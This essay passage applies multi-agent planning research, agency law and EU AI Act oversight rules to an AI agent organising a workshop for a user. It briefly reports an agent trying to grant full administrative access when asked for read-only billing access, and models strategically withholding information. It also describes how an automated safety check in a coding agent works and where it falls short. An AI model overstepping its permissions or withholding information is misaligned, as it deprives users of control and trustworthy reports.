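In Brafman and Domshlak's model, a planning problem consists of a set of facts, the actions each partner can perform, a starting situation and a goal. Each action *a* has preconditions pre(*a*), the facts that must hold before it, and effects eff(*a*), the facts it makes true or false. Let P(agent) be the set of all facts that appear in the preconditions or effects of any of the agent's actions, and define P(Ana) likewise. Then, with two partners,

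private facts of the agent = P(agent) \ P(Ana)

These are the facts in P(agent) that aren't in P(Ana). The other facts in P(agent) are public. An action is private if all its preconditions and effects are private facts, and one public fact is enough to make it public. (The paper's word for private is "internal".)

Brafman and Domshlak illustrate this with trucks that deliver packages. Driving is private because no other truck's actions depend on or change the truck's location. Loading a package is public if another truck could also pick up or drop the package at that place, because if one truck takes the package, another truck's plan to load it there will fail. A long delivery plan may therefore contain only a few public actions, with a lot of driving between them.

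Their method uses this pattern by first proposing which public actions each partner will take, and in what order. It checks that some partner's action establishes every public precondition in time and that no action undoes it before it is needed. Each partner then fills in its own private actions between the public ones, and if one of them can't, the method tries another proposal. Compared with planning for each partner alone, the extra work grows exponentially with only two quantities, roughly how densely the partners' actions affect one another and the largest number of public actions any one partner needs. It grows much more slowly, as a polynomial, with the length of the partners' plans.

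This worst-case result is about a computer's planning time, not human attention, but it is still relevant to the twelve hundred steps that Ana couldn't learn. If only four of them were public, the other 1,196 would add little to the work of fitting the agent's plan to hers.

### Four steps out of twelve

For the workshop, a step in the agent's plan counts as public if it depends on or changes something that Ana's steps also depend on or change. Four of the agent's twelve steps are public.

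| The agent's step | What it shares with Ana's plan | Ana's steps that involve it |
|---|---|---|
| Reserve a room | The dates | Choosing speakers, booking travel, publishing the programme |
| Pay the €2,000 deposit | The budget | Booking travel |
| Order the catering for €3,000 | The budget and the dates | Booking travel, publishing the programme |
| Send dated invitations | The dates | Booking travel, publishing the programme |

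The other eight steps involve venue listings, prices, menus, past attendees' addresses, an undated card and some receipts, none of which Ana needs for what she is doing. The choice of menu commits nobody to anything until the agent places the order.

This test is looser in one respect than Brafman and Domshlak's, which compares an action with everything the other partner is *able* to do, not only what it plans to do. In their example of rovers exploring a region, photographing a site is public because another rover could also take the picture. Ana is able to ring a caterer and choose a menu, so by that standard the choice of menu would be public, and so would nearly everything else the agent does. The stricter standard suits a planner that hasn't yet decided who will do what. Ana has already divided up the work, so comparing the agent's steps with those she plans to take is more useful.

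A part of the agent's plan can therefore become public or private when Ana's plan changes, even if the agent's plan stays the same. If she decides that the speakers will appear by video, she no longer spends anything, so the deposit becomes private. If she then wants to move the workshop by a week, the deposit becomes public again, because the cost of moving depends on whether the agent has paid it. If she invites a speaker with a severe nut allergy, the menu becomes public because the speaker's visit depends on it. If she decides to print the programme in the style of the invitation, the invitation's design becomes public too.

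Somebody has to compare the agent's steps with Ana's to sort them into public and private ones. If Ana does the sorting, she has to read all twelve steps to find the four that concern her. She could instead list what matters to her own plan, such as the dates and the budget, and have the agent report any step that affects them. This is close to Grosz and Kraus's suggestion that recipes list contested resources. It would probably have prevented the problem with the lasagna pan, but perhaps not the one with the mushrooms, which neither cook might have thought to mention.

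### When a message is worth its cost

A partner who doesn't know whether something matters to the other can still estimate how likely it is to matter. Kamar, Gal and Grosz (2009), in *Incorporating Helpful Behavior into Collaborative Planning*, extend SharedPlans to include such estimates. In their example, Alice is cooking the main course for a dinner party and Bob the appetizer. She believes he may be making stuffed mushrooms or some kind of salad, and learns that a guest is allergic to mushrooms. If she goes to look for Bob, her own dish may spoil.

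Alice's beliefs about Bob's recipe are represented as a tree with probabilities on its branches. One tree in the paper gives mushroom puffs a probability of 0.7 and divides the rest between two salads. Such a tree is much smaller than a list of every possible combination of recipes. With three recipes for each action, three steps in each recipe and two levels of steps, there are on the order of 3⁹, or 19,683, combinations, while the size of the tree is on the order of 9², or 81.

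Alice should tell Bob about the allergy if

U(told) − U(not told) > cost of telling him

where U is the expected value of the dinner to the group, given the recipes that Bob is likely to choose in each case. She can apply this rule without knowing what he is making.

Ana's agent could use the same calculation to decide when to interrupt her. Suppose it learns that the building closes at six, thinks there is a 10% chance that her programme runs later, and estimates that fixing the clash on the day would cost €500. If telling her now would avoid that cost, the message is worth €50 on average, and the agent should send it if the interruption costs her less than €50. With a 1% chance, the message would be worth €5 and could probably wait.

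Kamar and colleagues give a similar rule for asking. A partner should ask when the expected improvement in the plan, averaged over the possible answers by their probability, outweighs the burden of asking. The rule depends on how well the partner judges how much is changing. People who overestimate change ask needlessly, and people who expect none fail to ask when they should. If Ana assumes that the agent hasn't paid for anything yet, she has no reason to ask about a deposit.

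Kamar and colleagues tested the rules with computer players in a board game called Colored Trails. A player moves to a neighbouring square by giving up a chip of that square's colour, and some squares can turn into traps. One player, the observer, could see the traps, but its partner couldn't. The researchers varied how much the observer knew about the partner's chips, which determine the routes the partner can take. They also varied how uncertain the traps were and how much a message cost. The players had a reason to cooperate because their scores depended on each other's success.

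Over 500 games, players who used the rules for telling or asking did at least as well on average as players who always told their partner about the traps and players who never communicated. The rule for telling did at least as well as any other policy when the observer had a good idea of its partner's chips, as did the rule for asking when the traps were very uncertain. These results don't fully support the abstract's claim that the method did better in all cases.

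In another set of games, the observer could help by giving chips away. With good information about its partner's chips, an observer that used the rule did significantly better than one that gave away chips at random or gave none. When it was very unsure which chips its partner had, it mostly did not do significantly better or worse than one that never helped. Partners can thus coordinate using guesses about each other's plans, but their help becomes less valuable as the guesses get worse. The players also knew the penalty for each message, whereas an agent working for Ana would have to guess how disruptive an interruption would be for her.

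### Predicting a partner

Researchers who study human teams think partners need to know more about each other's actions than the formal theories require. Klein, Feltovich and colleagues (2004), in *Common Ground and Coordination in Joint Activity*, argue that partners must be able to predict each other's actions with reasonable accuracy, including how long the actions will take and how difficult they are. They call this interpredictability and hold that each partner has a duty to be predictable. Interpredictability depends largely on common ground, the relevant knowledge, beliefs and assumptions that partners share. Partners have to keep testing and repairing it, and how good it must be depends on the task; nodding, for example, may be enough in small talk but not in negotiating a contract.

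One of their cases comes from an operating theatre. During a quiet phase of brain surgery, the senior anaesthetist leaves to check on another patient. While he is away, the patient's heart slows and the resident overcorrects, so it beats too fast. The senior anaesthetist returns, glances at the monitors and remarks on the fast rate. In a few words, the resident lets him know that the heart had slowed first, and they can then look for the cause together. The senior anaesthetist needed to learn of the event that changed what they should do next, but he didn't need to follow every step the resident took.

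Common ground includes such past events, especially those that have closed off options. Klein and colleagues mention that a surgeon can't put back tissue after cutting it out. The non-refundable deposit also closes off options, though less drastically.

Another of the paper's examples, adapted from the computer scientists Philip Cohen and Hector Levesque, suggests that a person can predict a partner without knowing their whole plan. Bob wants to drive home from a party but doesn't know the way, so he follows Alice. If he knew her route, he wouldn't need to follow her. He only has to see her next turn in time to make it himself, and Alice has to drive slowly enough for him to do so.

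But Bob can see every turn Alice makes and still predict badly. If a third person arranged the convoy, he may not be sure that Alice has agreed to lead him. When she takes a lot of side streets, he may conclude that she is lost and stop following her. He needs to know that she has committed to getting him home, and he wouldn't learn that by watching her more closely.

In the workshop example, Ana can also predict most of what matters to her from the agent's public steps and their approximate timing. Brafman and Domshlak's model represents time only as the order of public actions, so it doesn't distinguish a three-week venue search from a three-minute one. The difference matters to Ana because the speakers' fares may go up while she waits for a date. The agent can still tell her, without describing the search, that it will probably have a room by Friday.

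The agent's response to a surprise is harder to predict. If the venue floods, neither the four public steps nor the eight private ones show whether the agent will look for another room on the same dates or a cheaper room on other dates. Ana would learn more from knowing what the agent won't change, for instance that it will keep the dates even if the room costs more. So interpredictability is a good reason to ask for more than the public steps, but mainly for timing, commitments and priorities, and only rarely for the private steps.

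According to Klein and colleagues, people who share expectations because they follow the same script can also draw conclusions from what a partner doesn't do. For example, if Ana hears nothing from the agent about the dates, she can conclude that they still stand only if it reliably reports every change to them.

### What the models leave out

Brafman and Domshlak assume that the partners have complete information and that the outcome of every action is certain. Under these assumptions Ana can ignore the private steps, because their only role is to make the public ones possible. Without them, an error in a private step can reach Ana through a public one. If the agent privately searches for rooms that seat 40, although it will invite 60 people, the reservation that follows still looks normal in a list of public steps. Grosz and Kraus don't assume that beliefs are correct, but they require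 people to believe that they can succeed at whatever they intend to do. They admit that this requirement is too strong and that a probability of success would be more realistic.

The test for public steps also assumes that someone has listed all of a step's effects. Searching Ana's e-mail for old addresses seems private, but if the search marks her new messages as read, she may miss a speaker's cancellation. The step would then have interfered with her plan through an effect that nobody listed.

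Steps may also interact because they happen at the same time. Shekhar (2021), in a doctoral thesis on planning for several agents, notes that the standard test problems often assume that simultaneous actions don't interact, or represent those that do as a single joint action. Suppose €8,000 remains after the deposit, and Ana and the agent both check the balance at noon. Ana sees enough for €6,000 of travel, and the agent sees enough for €3,000 of catering. If both then pay at once, they overspend by €1,000.

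Brafman and Domshlak also fix the goal in advance, and Kamar and colleagues assume that the partners know and agree on how much each outcome is worth to the group. But Ana may not know whether she would rather lose a speaker or serve a cheaper lunch until she has to choose. If she decides halfway through to hold a smaller and more expensive workshop, the number of invitations starts to affect her budget.

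In all these models, whether a step is private also depends only on whether it affects the success of the partners' actions. An e-mail search without side effects would be private in this sense even if the messages were very personal, but Ana might still want to be able to refuse it.

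## Which steps must a user be able to stop?

Ana's and the agent's subplans mesh whether or not the agent searches her e-mail for past attendees' addresses. She might still refuse the search for a reason unrelated to the workshop's success: her mailbox also holds letters from her doctor and a long quarrel with her brother.

A step can also matter a lot to her plan without needing her consent. If she asks for a room on 12 May and the agent reserves one with free cancellation, she has to hear about it before she books the speakers' flights. But she hardly needs to be able to stop the reservation, since she asked for it and can cancel it. So sorting the agent's steps into public and private ones helps to decide what it should tell her, but not which steps should wait for her permission.

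### Grounds for a veto

A user may need to be able to veto a step because it can't be undone, spends money or binds her to other people, exceeds the permission she gave, uses private data, or settles a matter of taste she never specified. Many steps fall under more than one of these grounds. The grounds differ in whether it would be enough for Ana to learn of the step afterwards.

If nobody can undo a step, a user who learns of it afterwards can only try to limit the damage. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2025) quotes the mathematician Norbert Wiener's 1960 warning that if a machine acts so fast and irrevocably that people can't intervene in time, they had better be quite sure they have given it the right purpose. Many steps, though, can be undone for a while. If the caterer accepts cancellations until Friday, Ana only has to know about the order by then. A report from the agent every evening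 would be enough for the catering, but not for the non-refundable deposit or the 60 invitations, which nobody can unsend.

It is often easier to get money back than to withdraw a promise. Agency law covers people who act on behalf of others. It calls the person who acts the agent and the person they act for the principal. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (2025) points out that agency law also deals with third parties, such as the caterer. A principal may have to perform a contract her agent made, and the rules depend heavily on what the third party knew about the relationship between the two. If courts treat AI agents the same way, Ana may still be bound by the catering contract even if she only heard of it this morning. For a €12 pack of name badges, it would be enough for the agent to send her a receipt in the evening.

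The limits of a permission are harder to see, because people rarely state them. In Kolt's example, someone tells an agent to make $1 million on a retail web platform from an investment of $100,000, without saying which platform to use, which customers to approach or how to advertise to them. Under the Restatement (Third) of Agency, an influential 2006 summary of American common law, a human agent in this position must interpret reasonably what the principal wants. The agent may also do whatever is necessary or incidental to the principal's objectives, and sometimes has to ask for clarification. Ana's agent could reasonably think a €2,000 deposit is incidental to reserving a room if the venue won't hold the room without one, but Ana could still reasonably be surprised by it.

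If she learns of such a step afterwards, she can accept it or narrow the permission for next time, but she has lost the choice she was entitled to. She also can't rely on the agent to ask her first, because an agent that misjudges its permission has no reason to ask. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a case inside the company in which someone asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing, and it tried to grant a role with full administrative control of the account. An automated check detected the mismatch and blocked the step.

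Whether Ana must be able to stop a step that uses private data depends largely on what happens to the data afterwards. If the agent picks out 60 addresses and discards everything else, she may be content to find out later, but probably not if the contents are passed on. Kolt worries that AI agents may use confidential information for purposes the user never requested, such as personalised marketing or training new models. Ana could object when she found out, but she couldn't make the information confidential again. Her veto also protects only her own interests, and the past attendees whose addresses the agent is collecting have no say.

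Taste is the weakest of the five grounds. The budget and the dates don't show whether Ana would rather serve soup or sandwiches, so the agent has to guess. Letting the agent choose first does little harm as long as she hears about the menu before the order becomes final. She would probably also benefit more from being offered two menus than from being able to reject one.

### When to ask and when to act

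Almost any step touches on one of these grounds to some degree, and an agent that asked about every such step would be little help. In *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999), the computer scientist Eric Horvitz proposed a way to decide when a program should interrupt. In a mixed-initiative interface, both the user and an automated service can take the lead. His test case was LookOut, a program that read each message a user opened in Microsoft Outlook and estimated how likely the user was to want to schedule something. It first learned to do this from about 1,000 messages, half of them relevant to scheduling.

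LookOut could then open the calendar and fill in an appointment, ask the user first, or do nothing. Let G be the user's goal of scheduling something, and p(G) its probability given what the message says. Each option has one utility u if the user has the goal and another if not, so its expected utility is

p(G) × u(option, G) + [1 − p(G)] × u(option, not G)

and the program should choose the option for which this is highest. The following utilities are made up but follow the pattern that Horvitz describes, in which an unwanted question does less harm than an unwanted action, and a needless question is a little worse than simply doing what the user wants.

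| | The user wants an appointment | The user doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Act | 1 | 0 |
| Ask | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Do nothing | 0.2 | 0.9 |

With these numbers, the program should do nothing if p(G) is below 1/3, ask if it is between 1/3 and 3/4, and act if it is above 3/4. For instance, when p(G) is 1/2, asking is worth 0.7, doing nothing 0.55 and acting 0.5.

Ana has already asked for a workshop, so doing nothing is rarely a serious option for her agent. For most steps it only has to choose between acting and asking. Let *p* now be the chance that she would object to the step, *L* the loss that a refusal would avert, and *c* the cost of interrupting her. Acting without asking costs *p* × *L* on average, and asking costs *c* whatever she answers. The agent should therefore ask when

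*p* × *L* > *c*

This simplified version of Horvitz's comparison is like the rule Alice used to decide whether to tell Bob about the mushroom allergy, except that the agent waits for an answer.

Suppose that interrupting Ana costs her €5. The agent thinks there is a 10% chance that she would object to the deposit, and a refusal would save the full €2,000. Going ahead without asking has an expected loss of 0.1 × €2,000 = €200, so the agent should ask. It thinks there is a 20% chance that she would object to the menu, but lunch would be only €20 worse in her eyes. The expected loss is 0.2 × €20 = €4, so it should go ahead. The agent should ask about the deposit and not the menu, even though she is twice as likely to object to the menu. It should go ahead with the deposit without asking only if it is at least 99.75% sure that she would agree, whereas 75% is enough for the menu.

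Some interruptions are also more disruptive than others. In Horvitz's account, an unwanted action does more harm when the user is deep in another task. People spent longer on long messages before they were ready to schedule anything, so LookOut waited longer after they opened one before offering to help. Ana's agent could similarly wait until she is off the phone to ask about the deposit, as long as the venue will keep the room until then.

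The simple rule applies to one step at a time, so small losses can add up. A hundred steps like the menu, each with an expected loss of €4, would cost Ana €400 on average without the agent asking her about any of them. If the agent put them all into one question, reading it properly might take €20 worth of her attention, which would be worthwhile if she caught even a tenth of the expected loss. This is a good argument for letting users approve a whole plan at once, although it depends on how much they catch.

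The agent could also announce that it will pay the deposit at five o'clock unless Ana objects. She could still stop the payment but wouldn't have to reply otherwise, so the message would interrupt her less. But her silence might mean only that she hasn't seen the message, so this approach suits the menu better than the deposit.

### Who estimates the numbers?

When an agent estimates *p*, it is estimating the chance that it has misunderstood Ana. If it has, it may well be confident that she would agree. Suppose it puts the chance that she would object to the deposit at 0.1% instead of 10%. The expected loss then falls from €200 to €2, and the agent pays without asking. It may also be wrong about *L*, because the invoice shows the price of the deposit but not that Ana has half-promised a speaker another week. Kolt mentions proposals to train agents to remain uncertain about their principals'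 goals, which would make them more likely to seek clarification. That would help with overconfidence, but not with facts the agent has no way to discover.

Horvitz's LookOut came with default utilities, but users could enter their own or directly set the two probabilities at which it would start asking and start acting. Few people could rate an unwanted appointment on a scale from zero to one, but many could give a rule such as "ask me before you spend more than €100". This rule sets a threshold on the size of the loss and ignores how likely Ana is to object, so it will sometimes lead to needless questions. But it works just as well when the agent is overconfident.

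Developers choose the defaults, and they don't face the same losses as users. A developer may lose customers if its product interrupts them too often, but it doesn't pay for Ana's lost deposit. Kolt notes that for-profit companies build the most advanced agents, and doubts that these agents will by default show users the single-minded loyalty that the law expects of human agents. Users should therefore know what the thresholds are and be able to change them.

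### A right to refuse

The e-mail search raises a different problem, because Ana may have a right to decide who reads her e-mails. Suppose the agent is 98% sure that she wouldn't mind, and values the harm to her at €50 if she does. The expected loss is 0.02 × €50 = €1, so the rule allows the search. But if Ana has that right, predicting that she would agree doesn't give the agent permission. Similarly, a neighbour with your spare key shouldn't go through your desk just because they are 98% sure you wouldn't mind.

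Agency law partly supports this objection. An agent must stay within the authority the principal has granted, and doesn't gain more authority because a step would probably do her little harm. Forecasts do play a part, because the agent has to infer what the principal wants in order to interpret her instructions. But the agent is inferring what she has already allowed, not what she would allow if asked.

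*L* could include the wrong of bypassing her, but somebody would have to put a price on that wrong. If it adds €1,000 to the €50, the expected loss becomes 0.02 × €1,050 = €21 and the agent has to ask. But if the price must always be high enough to make the agent ask, the calculation no longer affects the decision.

If respecting Ana's rights required a separate question for every mailbox, calendar and contact list, she would spend much of her day answering and might soon stop reading the questions. She can instead exercise her right in advance, for example by telling the agent once that it may search her e-mail for addresses but may not open anything from her doctor. The agent would then have her consent to search, even though she wouldn't hear of each search. On this view, the expected-cost rule is compatible with the right to refuse, provided that Ana decides which kinds of step need her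 consent and the agent uses the rule only for choices she has left to it.

Instructions of this kind are standing permissions and prohibitions. A prohibition is Ana's advance veto over steps she may never hear of, and a permission gives up her veto in advance. She gives both before she knows the circumstances, so they work best for similar steps. If she permits any payment of up to €3,000, the deposit and the catering are each within the limit, but the workshop still goes €1,000 over budget once she has paid for the speakers' travel. The agent can therefore have her consent for every step and still spend money that her own plan needs, just as plans can mesh without consent.

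### Where products drew the line in late 2026

OpenAI lets users set standing permissions for reading information and taking actions in the accounts they connect to ChatGPT (*Managing app permissions in ChatGPT*). According to OpenAI's overview of connected apps, the options may include "Always ask", allowing the agent to read, allowing low-risk actions and, for some apps, allowing everything. Under "Always ask", ChatGPT asks even before it reads information from an app, as OpenAI's guidance for workplace administrators explains. Ana could therefore insist on a prompt before the e-mail search, even if the agent considered it harmless.

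Some actions on websites need the user's confirmation regardless of any general permission. OpenAI says ChatGPT's site tools ask for confirmation before sensitive activities such as sharing personal information, making a purchase or deleting something. MacStories' *Hands-On with ChatGPT Work's New Cloud Browser Feature* reports a similar arrangement in ChatGPT Work, OpenAI's product for longer tasks. By default, the agent asks before it uses a website. Users can relax this setting, but consequential actions still need separate confirmation.

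According to *Safety and approvals*, from the French company Mistral, the company's Work agent stops for approval before it creates, modifies, sends, posts or deletes anything in an external system. That would cover the 60 invitations. A search that only reads Ana's e-mail isn't on the list, although it is the step she has the most personal reason to refuse.

Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, now asks users for approval less often. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* says that when auto mode was introduced, Claude Code still asked by default for approval of every file write and shell command. In auto mode, a second model reviews the agent's actions and blocks those it classifies as too risky. Anthropic made auto mode the default on most individual and team plans in August 2026, partly because users were approving 97% of prompts. On 22 October, it announced that auto mode would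 become the default in most of its other Claude apps the following week.

Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code shows which grounds for a veto the automated check takes over from the user. By default, it blocks the agent from irreversibly destroying files that existed before the session, sending sensitive data to outside services, and taking actions that go beyond the user's request. These correspond to irreversibility, private data and exceeded permission. The check doesn't cover taste, and it wouldn't be much use there, because a safe action may still not be what the user wants. Auto mode also encourages the agent to keep working without stopping for clarifying questions. Claude Code goes back to asking the user after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session.

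Users can still reserve decisions for themselves with standing rules, and a rule that denies a kind of action applies in every mode. They can also state a limit in conversation, such as "wait until I review before deploying", and the check will enforce it until they lift it. But Anthropic warns that such a limit can be lost when the software condenses a long session, because the check rereads the conversation each time and the message may be gone. The company recommends a deny rule when users need a guarantee.

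Permission given in conversation has to be specific. If a user says the agent may "force-push" (overwrite the history of shared code), the check still blocks it until the user also names the branch. The approval then covers one force-push unless the user makes it a standing approval. No approval in conversation is enough for sending code or secrets outside. According to Anthropic, the user has to leave auto mode or run the command personally.

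Approving a plan, by contrast, can cover many steps at once. When Claude Code presents a plan, the user can approve it and let the agent continue in auto mode, approve it but review each edit, or send it back for further planning. With the first option, the automated check largely replaces the user's veto over individual edits. If Ana had approved a twelve-step list this way, including a line about reserving a room, the agent might not have asked her about the room again, even to check whether she accepted a non-refundable deposit.

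An automated check makes sense for dangers that people tend to miss, and Anthropic reports that its check caught more dangerous commands than human reviewers did in its own study. The company still recommends that users personally review high-stakes changes to live systems. But someone who wants to decide for herself wants more than to prevent accidents. The check could reliably stop the agent from leaking Ana's letters without giving her any say in whether it reads them.

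### The duty to inform and the stop button

The law offers two models of what an agent's user is entitled to. One is the duty to inform in agency law. As Kolt quotes it, section 8.11 of the Restatement requires an agent to make a reasonable effort to give the principal facts that the agent knows or should know, if the agent knows the principal would wish to have them or if they are material to the agent's duties. The agent has the burden of showing that it disclosed enough.

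This duty to inform covers more than the public steps, because Ana may wish to know about the e-mail search even though it affects none of her bookings. But it covers less than the whole plan, since she has no evident wish to know the order in which the agent compared venues. It would apply when she is about to move the workshop and doesn't know that the agent has paid the deposit. However, it doesn't require the agent to wait before acting. An agent with authority to pay could meet the duty by paying at noon and telling her five minutes later. Only the rules on authority, and the occasional duty to seek clarification, would make it stop and ask.

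Kolt says the duty is hard to apply to AI agents because it is unclear what such a system "knows" or "should know". How to find out what information a model holds, and whether it reports that information accurately, is an open scientific question, and some models have strategically withheld information. He also considers a stricter rule, under which the law would presume an agent disloyal until it explained how its actions serve the user. *Towards Agentic AI Governance* (2026) observes that proposals of this kind rely heavily on common law and leave out civil, religious and customary legal systems, which limits how far the model extends.

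The other model is human oversight under the European Union's AI Act. The consolidated text in the European Commission's *Article 14* requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can effectively oversee them while they are in use. The people responsible must be able to monitor the system and to interpret, disregard, override or reverse its output. They must also be able to intervene or to halt the system "in a safe state" with a stop button or something similar. These measures must be proportionate to the system's risks, autonomy and context of use.

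None of these duties applies yet. An amending law, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed most of the rules for high-risk systems, which were originally due on 2 August 2026 (White & Case, *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*). Article 14 will now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone high-risk systems, which Annex III lists by use, and from 2 August 2028 to those covered by the product laws in Annex I (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 14*). An agent that organises a workshop probably won't count as high-risk, but one that screens job applicants might.

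Article 14 focuses on the power to stop a system, whereas the duty to inform focuses on what the principal knows. For most high-risk systems, Article 14 doesn't require anyone to approve a step before the system takes it. The exception is remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, where at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. The law can waive this requirement for policing and border control where it would be disproportionate. With other systems, a person who can stop the system still has to notice in time that they should. The European Commission's text reflects this problem by requiring that overseers remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output.

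Stopping an agent in a safe state can also be difficult when its steps need to be completed together. If Ana presses the button after 30 of the 60 invitations have gone out, half of the guests have a date and the other half have heard nothing. Someone then has to send the remaining invitations or write to the first 30 guests again, and the agent can't do either while it is stopped.

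## What can a summary of a plan safely leave out?

An agent that has to tell its user only what matters needs a way to shorten its plan. Ana's agent could group its first five steps under "arrange the venue", the next three under "arrange catering" and the three after that under "invite people", and keep "file the receipts" as it is. Ana would then read four lines instead of twelve. Whether she can rely on this summary depends on what the agent left out, and planning researchers have worked out conditions under which she can.

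### Steps that stand for other steps

These researchers treat a plan as a hierarchy, with "hold the workshop" at the top, "arrange catering" as one of the steps below it, and ordering the food further down. An abstract step such as "arrange catering" stands for the steps beneath it, and each way of filling it in is a *refinement*. Some abstract steps require all the steps beneath them, while others offer alternatives, and the agent takes exactly one. To arrange the catering, Ana's agent has to search, choose and order, but it could order either a cold buffet for €2,000 or a hot lunch for €3,000.

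Working from the top down saves effort because a planner can settle the outline before it looks at the details, but the outline may ignore something important. ABSTRIPS, a planning program from 1974, ranked facts by how critical they were and left the less critical ones out of its first draft. *Decision-Theoretic Planning* (2011) recommends treating such a draft as a guide to finding a solution, not as a solution itself. According to *The Fast Downward Planning System* (2011), the draft is not generally guaranteed to resemble any reasonable detailed plan. If Ana's agent ranked the budget low, its draft might combine a castle with a five-course dinner and exceed the budget.

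### Must and may

In *Abstract Reasoning for Planning and Coordination*, Clement, Durfee and Barrett (2007) summarize each abstract step by recording everything that any refinement of it could need, use or change. They leave out which refinement each need, use or change belongs to, and most of the information about when it would occur.

Their running example is a factory with three managers. The production manager has to make a part called H. She first makes a part G from parts A and B, on either machine M1 or machine M2, and then turns G into H on M2. The summary of "make H" includes the following conditions:

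- part A *must* be available at the start;
- machine M1 *may* have to be available at some point;
- part H *must* be available at the end.

"Must" means that a condition holds in every refinement, and "may" means that it holds in at least one. The summary also records roughly when a condition holds, using the labels "first", "last", "always" and "sometimes". The plan makes part G itself, so G isn't listed among the things the plan needs from outside. But G is still listed among the conditions that hold during the work, because another manager could take it away before the production manager has used it.

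To produce these summaries, someone first writes down the conditions of the most detailed steps. A program then works upward, deriving each abstract step's summary from the summaries of the steps directly below it. If one step needs something that an earlier one supplies, the program leaves that need off the list of outside requirements. If only some of the alternative ways to carry out a step need something, the program lists it as something the step may need, rather than must need.

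Amounts work in a similar way, and Clement and colleagues note that they can stand for costs as well as physical resources. The program takes the lowest and highest amounts among alternatives, and adds the amounts for steps that all use up the same supply. The catering costs €2,000–3,000, depending on the menu, and the deposit is €2,000. Ana would therefore read "venue and catering, €4,000–5,000" before the agent has chosen a menu.

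### Three verdicts

Let the agent's spending lie between *l* and *u*, let Ana spend *t*, and let *B* be the budget. There are three possibilities:

*u* + *t* ≤ *B*: the plans fit, whichever refinement the agent chooses

*l* + *t* > *B*: the plans can't fit, whichever refinement it chooses

otherwise: it depends on the refinement

With a budget of €10,000, the answer depends on Ana's travel costs.

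| Speakers' travel | Total | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| €5,000 | €9,000–10,000 | Fits with either menu |
| €6,000 | €10,000–11,000 | Depends on the menu |
| €6,500 | €10,500–11,500 | Fits with neither menu |

If Ana caps travel at €5,000, she needs no more detail about the money. If she spends €6,000, someone has to check the details under "arrange catering". They can skip the venue details, because the deposit is €2,000 in every refinement. If Ana checks the catering, she finds that the buffet fits the budget exactly and the hot lunch is €1,000 over, so she can rule out the hot lunch and leave everything else to the agent. If she spends €6,500, reading the menus won't help, because even the buffet is too expensive. She has to spend less on travel or give the agent a different plan to work with.

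These verdicts are only about money, and the dates must pass the same kind of test for the subplans to mesh. If the summary reads "12 or 13 May" and Ana has already published a programme for the 12th, she also has to open the venue line.

Clement and colleagues call the first verdict "CanAnyWay", and they reach the second when a test they call "MightSomeWay" fails. They illustrate all three with a rover that can cross a stretch of Mars by several paths, which require a peak of either 4 or 6 watts. With 6 watts available, the rover can take any path, with 4 watts only some, and with 3 watts none. If a planner had only the overall range of the rover's power use, 0 to 6 watts, it couldn't determine that 3 watts is too little. The lower end of a range is useful for Ana too. If the agent's summary read "venue and catering, up to €5,000", she could learn from it that the plans fit, but never that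 they can't.

When a summary leaves a possible conflict undecided, the program can open just part of the plan. Under one of the paper's search rules, it first opens the steps involved in the largest number of possible conflicts. If the factory's maintenance and stock plans might clash over a transport vehicle, the program opens one of those two and leaves the production plan closed.

The method loses some information. The production manager needs machine M2 whatever she does, because only M2 can make H, but her top-level summary lists M2 as something she *may* need from outside. The program uses information from only one level down, which doesn't show that the need for M2 in making G and the release of M2 afterwards always occur together. The quick test for impossible combinations also misses some. Both errors make a case look undecided when it isn't, which leads to some unnecessary reading,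 but neither produces a false assurance that the plans fit.

A plan that is certain to fit may still be a poor one. In the factory, the program took 1.9 seconds to find a schedule from the top-level summaries: service the machines, then make the part, then move the stock. This schedule works however the managers fill in their own plans, but only one manager is busy at a time, and the job takes 210 units of time. Using some of the detail beneath the summaries cut the job to 180 units, but that schedule took 69 seconds to compute. A more detailed schedule cut it to 170 units and took 667 seconds to compute. Ana faces a similar choice. Capping travel at €5,000 is safe, but if the agent then orders the buffet, she has €1,000 left that could have paid for another speaker.

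### When the guarantee fails

The summaries are only as complete as the conditions someone wrote down for the most detailed steps. If nobody listed that the e-mail search marks new messages as read, every summary above that step omits that effect, and Ana gets a false assurance that nothing in the agent's plan affects hers. She has no reason to open the step, because nothing looks undecided.

Some kinds of summary omit temporary effects by design. *Efficient Decision-Theoretic Planning* (2013) describes a way to condense a sequence of actions that keeps the end effects and drops the changes in between. Suppose the agent puts a €1,500 hold on the shared card on Monday to keep a second venue available, and releases it on Wednesday. A summary of the end effects would leave out the hold, but if Ana tries to book flights on Tuesday, the hold may push the card over its limit. Clement and colleagues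 avoid this by recording separately how much of a resource a step uses while it is under way and how much remains used up afterwards.

A summary can also be correct but too vague to help. "Venue and catering, €1,000–9,000" leaves Ana undecided at almost any travel cost. Ranges often widen when they are added together because the summary omits which choices go together. Suppose the agent is choosing between a €2,500 venue with a €2,000 caterer and a €1,500 venue with a €3,000 caterer. Either way it will spend €4,500. But if it summarises the venue as €1,500–2,500 and the catering as €2,000–3,000, the sum is €3,500–5,500. If travel costs €5,500, Ana would have to look at the details behind both ranges to learn that the total is exactly €10,000.

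In such cases she might have done better to read the detailed plan straight away. Clement and colleagues found something similar in one version of a test with several rovers, where tasks rarely competed for the same thing more than once. Summaries usually helped, but in many cases they made planning noticeably slower, because the planner wasted time on the higher levels and still had to work through the details.

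Finally, Ana may care about something the summary doesn't cover. The line "catering, €2,000–3,000, 12 May" can be complete about cost and date, and she may still be upset to find that both menus are full of meat. Adding diet to the summary would solve this, but only if somebody knew that diet mattered, and no summary can cover everything that might matter to someone. The agent can at least state what its summary covers, for example "checked for dates and cost only". Ana would then know not to assume the food is fine just because the summary doesn't mention it.

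### Explaining a plan to someone who is surprised by it

Other research examines what to tell people who don't understand why a machine chose its plan. *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation* (Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2017) is based on the observation that a person and a robot can have different models of the same task. A model here consists of the starting situation, the goal, and the available actions with their preconditions, effects and costs. The lowest-cost plan in the robot's model may look silly in the person's.

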